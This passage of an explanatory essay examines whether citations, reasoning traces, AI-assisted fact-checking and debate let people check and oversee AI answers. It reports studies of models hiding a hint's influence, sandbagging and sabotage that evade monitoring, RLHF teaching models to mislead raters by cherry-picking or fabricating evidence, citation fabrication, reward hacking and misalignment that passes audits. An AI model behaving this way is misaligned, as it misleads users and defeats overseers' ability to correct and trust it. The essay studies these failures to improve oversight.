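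The difference between the reasoning and the answer matters more to ordinary readers. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. A more benign explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint changed it.

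Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, asked a different question, which is whether the written steps affect the answer at all. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the model goes on to a wrong answer, the written step probably mattered. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, this happened in:

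- 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems
- 22.3% on questions of general and academic knowledge
- 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems

The researchers used different kinds of alteration on the mathematics problems than on the others, so they ran further tests to separate the effects of alteration and difficulty. Difficulty accounted for nearly all of the explained variation. They conclude that an overseer learns nothing from a chain of thought on easy tasks, because the model ignores it, and that on hard tasks errors spread before anyone can intervene.

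Both conclusions seem too strong. A person can find a slip in her notes and still get the right answer without the notes being worthless. The original, unaltered steps may have described the model's reasoning well, and Jia and Mu distinguish what they measured from full faithfulness. If errors spread on hard problems, that also helps someone checking a finished answer, because a mistake in the text is then a good reason to doubt the conclusion. The reasoning behind the ten-year claim may therefore be more worth reading than the reasoning behind the subtraction. The study tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this holds for current commercial systems.

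OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, the technical document released with Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

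These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. They show what Astra can do under instruction, but provide little evidence of how often it would mislead a council that asked about buses. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in seemingly unrelated text. Still, OpenAI's admission that reasoning has become less readable is fairly credible, because the company has tried to keep it readable and had little incentive to announce the decline. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

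AI models' reasoning could become harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more computation without producing text. They were mainly concerned that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

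Most of this research concerns models that hide something, but in the council's case the purchase price may never have entered the system's reasoning. An accurate chain of thought would then omit the price too, so reading it would help only someone who noticed the omission.

### Weighing evidence and values

Even if all these replies succeed, the council still has to decide whether to switch to electric buses. The answer may cite the mileage and the purchase price, a program may have rerun the sums, the trace may show that the system read report C, and the chain of thought may accurately report the system's reasoning. The council would then know that each electric bus will cost the town $210,000 more over ten years and have a shorter range in winter, but not whether the town should accept that.

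Part of that decision is weighing evidence. Report B might come from a bus manufacturer, while a transit authority elsewhere reports much higher running costs. The system can cite both, and would score better on Rasheed and colleagues' third measure if it pointed out the conflict. But neither document shows how much to trust the other. The system might cite a third source on the reliability of manufacturers' figures, and would then have to judge how well that source applied to this manufacturer. Citations can support many of the considerations in such a judgment, but the system still has to combine them. A reader can check that step only by weighing the evidence herself.

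The rest depends on values, such as how much the town would pay for cleaner air and quieter streets, or how many cancelled journeys its passengers would tolerate in January. A system could cite a government agency that recommends electric buses, and the citation would pass the AIS test. But it would show only that the agency recommended them, possibly for a warmer, richer town.

People also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Ticket prices at the aquarium varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest price and the weekend price. In a separate task, one of the three noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes but decided five was probably enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that these standards were personal and often changed during the task. Even a very good record can't show an auditor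 whether a recommendation is right for the user if the auditor doesn't share the user's preferences.

A system can still make its judgments easier to inspect. It could replace a recommendation to switch within five years with a statement that switching makes sense if ten years of cleaner air from one bus is worth more than $210,000 to the town. The council can check the figure and supply its own value. This is better than an unexplained recommendation, but it covers only the considerations the system included. If the system had left out report C, the council would still compare cleaner air with money, when it should also ask whether the buses could finish their routes in January.

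## Citations as evidence for people who train and oversee models

The council member's judgment of the bus answer affects one town. When a rater working for an AI developer approves the same answer, the approval becomes training data, and the model learns to write more answers like it. Citations can save the rater as much effort as they save the council member. But if the rater doesn't notice that the answer omits winter range, training may teach the model to leave out similar information in its answers to other towns.

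### References for raters

WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions with citations, collected references mainly so that raters could judge the accuracy of its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and quote from pages. When it quoted a passage, the software confirmed that the words were on the page and saved them as a reference. The model then wrote its answer from the saved passages.

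Like Bohnet and colleagues, Nakano and colleagues argue that references spare raters from researching each answer themselves. They add that it is easier to write clear instructions for judging whether a source supports a claim than for judging whether the claim is true, so raters should agree more often and developers should need fewer ratings.

The ratings became a training signal in four steps:

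1. People used the browser to answer about 6,000 questions, mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Raters compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, each with its own references, and said which was better.
3. A reward model learned to predict these choices. It read a question, an answer and its references, and produced a score *r*.
4. The researchers used the score to train the answering model by reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of up to 64 answers.

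The scores are related to the raters' choices by the Bradley-Terry formula that Miroyan and colleagues used, without the term for an answer's features:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. The training penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.31 if the answer raters chose scored one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. The formula doesn't depend on whether either answer is true, so the reward model learns what raters preferred, which is useful only to the extent that raters prefer true answers.

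The ratings improved the answers by the raters' own standard. In 68% of comparisons, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model that only imitated people. In 56%, they preferred it to the human demonstrators' answers, which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve. New raters, who saw the answers without references, preferred them to the top Reddit answers 69% of the time, so the links can't explain that result. But raters found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. On TruthfulQA's misleading questions, 75% of the answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. One answer said that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

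Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in questions. They also noted that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behavior if the model happened to try it. WebGPT could only search and follow links, so it could not do this directly.

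Picking the best of many answers can also make a rare fault common. Suppose 1 in 20 of a system's draft answers about buses leaves out winter range, and raters like these drafts because they sound more decisive. The chance that 64 drafts include at least one with this fault is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If the reward model has learned the raters' preference and scores such drafts highest, nearly every answer users see will have the fault. GopherCite selected its answers this way, so the same concern applies to it.

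### Evidence without verdicts

Developers can also give raters an AI assistant for checking answers. This is a form of amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge AI outputs that they could not judge well alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to a realistic sample of user prompts in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

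The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotes, explained whether each claim was accurate, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

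The AI's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI got 60.5% right and the human majority got 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers next tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten groups. One worked without help, and the others saw different combinations of search results, quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, or two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual raters' accuracy for three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.

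| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Evidence raised accuracy by four or six points, depending on which of the paper's figures for unassisted accuracy is right. The main chart gives 69.3%, while the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the breakdown by verdict better. Of the nine kinds of help, only evidence produced a statistically significant improvement. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong.

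Adding reasoning and verdicts caused overreliance. Raters accepted more of the AI's correct judgments, but they did much worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. A bonus worth an hour's pay for accurate work didn't reduce the overreliance. The result matches what Si and colleagues found with ChatGPT's explanations and what the CSIRO researchers found with tables of AI answers.

The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If raters kept the accuracy shown in the last two columns, showing them the AI's verdicts would produce better results than showing them evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of sentences. A developer who tested an assistant on a typical mixture of sentences could easily conclude that raters should see its verdicts, but those verdicts would do harm on the hard cases, where human judgment adds the most.

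The researchers next collected about six ratings per sentence from people who saw the evidence, and took the majority vote. This raised accuracy on the 280 sentences to 84.5% and the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

The AI alone misjudged about 236 sentences, and the combined system misjudged about 167. The published figures imply that the AI was confident about roughly 125 of those 167, so its verdict stood without human review. Giving raters better evidence can't reduce those 125 mistakes unless the system also sends raters more sentences, or different ones.

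Routing by confidence also depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues warn that future models might sabotage the rating process. A model that gave the same false verdict on nearly every run would have high confidence by this measure, so people would never see the sentence it misjudged.

The 91.3% figure may partly reflect practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced it. In a later round with practised raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full output, including its confidence, reduced accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The combined system scored 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence.

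Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes the combined system look slightly better than it is. Dividing the work between people and the AI still did better than the AI alone in every round, whereas quoted evidence helped only the less practised raters.

### Debate over a text the judge can't see

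An assistant that selects evidence can also leave out something important. Debate is a form of amplified oversight in which a second model argues for the opposite answer, so it has a reason to bring up what the first one omitted. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model with access to the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and then a judge who couldn't see the story chose an answer.

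The debaters could quote the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if its exact words appeared there. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. For comparison, they tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. That answer is wrong half the time.

| What the judge had | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
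| Only the question and two answers | 60% | 48% |
| One model arguing for an answer | 78% | 54% |
| Two models debating | 88% | 76% |

A further test with AI judges separated the quotations from the arguments. Judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. They did best when they saw only quotations, because the arguments helped whichever debater was defending the wrong answer. Similarly, DeepMind found that quoted evidence alone was safer than evidence with the AI's reasoning and verdict.

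Debate can expose some errors that checking citations can't. If one model quoted report B on the low running cost of electric buses, its opponent could quote report C on winter range, and the council member would learn of a problem she hadn't thought to look for. That works only if the opponent has report C and uses it. When human judges chose the wrong answer in these debates, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

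The hidden story also made the task unusually suitable for quotations. Each question had a clear answer in the text, and a verified quotation could show the judge part of that text. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The judges' handicap was also artificial, since people with access to the text would probably score at least 89%. Debate mostly replaced reading that the judges could have done themselves, whereas an overseer may have every document and still be unable to follow the reasoning.

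Debate has had weaker results when nothing is hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was consistent only on reading tasks where the judge lacked the text.

People have benefited more than AI judges in some of these settings. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser didn't help overall. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of them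 started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference.

That is an improvement, but guessing between the two answers would score 50%. A developer who trained a model on verdicts that were right 57.6% of the time would reward many false answers. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Replacing human judges with weaker models may therefore lose some of the benefit.

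Ordinary cited answers resemble consultancy more than debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position in consultancy. It also reports that many errors in human consultancy experiments arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. The council member has the same problem with her bus answer, but the error rates from those experiments don't apply to her because nobody has told the system to argue for a false conclusion.

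### When training rewards persuasion

The number of advisers also affects the results of selecting for persuasive answers. Khan and colleagues generated several arguments at each turn and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. This made AI judges more accurate in debates, because debaters became relatively better at defending the right answer, but less accurate in consultancy, where a single adviser argues without an opponent. A developer who trains a model on raters' preferences between cited answers selects for persuasion in much the same way, usually without an opponent.

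This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports a case in which training on human feedback made a model no better at its tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often. On question answering, the model learned to defend wrong answers, including by cherry-picking or fabricating evidence. The researchers used standard training methods and hadn't set out to produce a misleading model.

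It is harder to show that this kind of training causes models to invent citations. Naboulsi (2026) asked open models at different stages of training 900 legal, scientific and medical questions, a third of which had no correct citation (*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*). Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models, which have only learned to predict text, to 56.7% in models with further training.

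Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models but not, on average, in the base models. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points with 12 models and by 41.5 with 15. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so the request for sources itself seems to matter.

These results fit reward hacking, but a simpler explanation is that further training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that can't recall a real source may follow an instruction to cite by making one up. Naboulsi also predicted that further training would raise fabrication most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The paper's answer to its title is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current commercial systems with search.

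Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no data on whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A crude evaluator could therefore reward invented sources, though evaluators in actual use may behave differently. Hou and colleagues tested four AI judges on scientific answers. Skywork, the only one specially trained as a reward model, penalized extra citations. Having one standard deviation more citations than the competing answer reduced an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 percentage points.

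A developer can remove much of the incentive to invent sources by having the evaluator open them. DeepRubric already does this in part, by rewarding citations whose text supports the claim. Cherry-picking is harder to prevent because each selected passage may support its claim, so the evaluator has to know what the answer left out.

One response is to train the model against a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried this on mathematics problems at Google DeepMind. The same model played both solver and critic, and a weaker AI judge voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. For example, if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

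Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked answers against the known solutions. Kenton and colleagues consider the peak less important than the fact that accuracy held up as training continued, because a developer without known solutions can't tell when to stop training.

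The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it learned to write at length and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured longer text. A 150-word limit prevented this but also restricted what the critic could explain.

The problems had checkable answers and no sources to cite, so the study can't show that a critic would prevent cherry-picking in research reports. Oversight may also get harder as models grow stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared four oversight games. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

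### From facts to conduct

All these methods help someone judge an answer. People who oversee AI systems also want to know what a system did, what it is trying to achieve and what it will do in situations nobody has tested. The table applies such questions to the bus system.

| Question | What someone could cite | What the source leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the town have 84 diesel buses? | Report A | Whether the count is right |
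| Did the system open report C? | Its search log | Why the answer doesn't mention winter range |
| Does it favour one manufacturer? | A large sample of its answers | Whether the cause is its sources or its training |
| Would it give honest advice if it controlled the bus budget? | Tests in similar situations | Whether it would behave the same way outside a test |

Report A can settle the number of buses because somebody has counted them. Similarly, the log can settle whether the system opened report C, since the log records what the system did. But no document records what the system will do next year, so a source can only support a prediction.

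Questions about a system's aims have the same problem. If the council member asked the system whether it had any hidden aims, it could answer no and cite its developer's safety report. The citation might pass the AIS test, because a reader would agree that, according to the developer, tests found no such aims. The council member would still have to decide how far to trust those tests. The model's stated reasoning could provide more evidence, though it can be incomplete and is becoming harder to monitor in some models.

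Tests can miss a problem even when the developer knows it is there. Naboulsi describes an experiment by Qi and colleagues (2026), who trained a model on 80 tasks they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. The model then misbehaved in situations very different from those tasks. Yet in the developer's automated audit and many of its standard evaluations, the model looked as well aligned overall as before the training. An auditor who cited those evaluations accurately would still have given a misleading picture of the model.

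Mistakes of this kind are also hard to count. Jain and colleagues could measure what raters missed because trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence. They point out that some fields, such as moral reasoning, may have no good way to produce such labels. Researchers studying a model's aims can create a known answer by deliberately training a flaw into the model, much as the CSIRO researchers planted errors in their tables. But flaws that arise on their own may be harder to find.

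### How much of the work carries over

Optimists can accept these limits and still argue that checking facts is a real part of oversight, and that overseers can reuse its tools and habits for harder questions. Good evidence supports the first claim. WebGPT's raters judged cited answers, and their judgments changed what the system produced. Overseers can also check some of what AI agents report about their own work. For example, evaluators used the code and logs to disprove the AI Scientist's claim that it had improved training efficiency in an experiment.

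The evidence on oversight tools is more mixed. In several experiments, people or AI judges did better with quoted evidence than with a model's arguments or verdicts, so quoted evidence is a sensible starting point for other tools. But the task in those experiments was to judge whether a statement was true or what a text said. The programmers who checked an AI agent's work had all the code and still missed most of the hidden defects. Seeing the evidence seems to help people less when they don't know what to look for.

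The use of a critic has carried over from questions about stories to training on mathematics, but the mathematical version didn't use quotations, so it is evidence for debate and only weak evidence for citations. Khan and colleagues suggest that debaters in other fields could use other evidence, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They didn't test this, and they note that stronger models may know things that no source states and no tool can easily verify.

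There is least evidence about habits. The DeepMind raters improved considerably with practice, as did the programmers once they had seen their earlier results, but both groups improved at the task they were practising. Carro and colleagues came closer to testing transfer by asking some participants about a related subtopic after a debate. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the questions tested beliefs about the same general topic, not skill at checking.

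Researchers could test the optimist's claim directly by giving experienced citation checkers and newcomers the same agent logs, some with planted sabotage, and comparing how much of the sabotage each group found. If the experienced checkers did better only when a log contained a false statement, their skill would help them audit what agents report but not notice an action that nobody had described.
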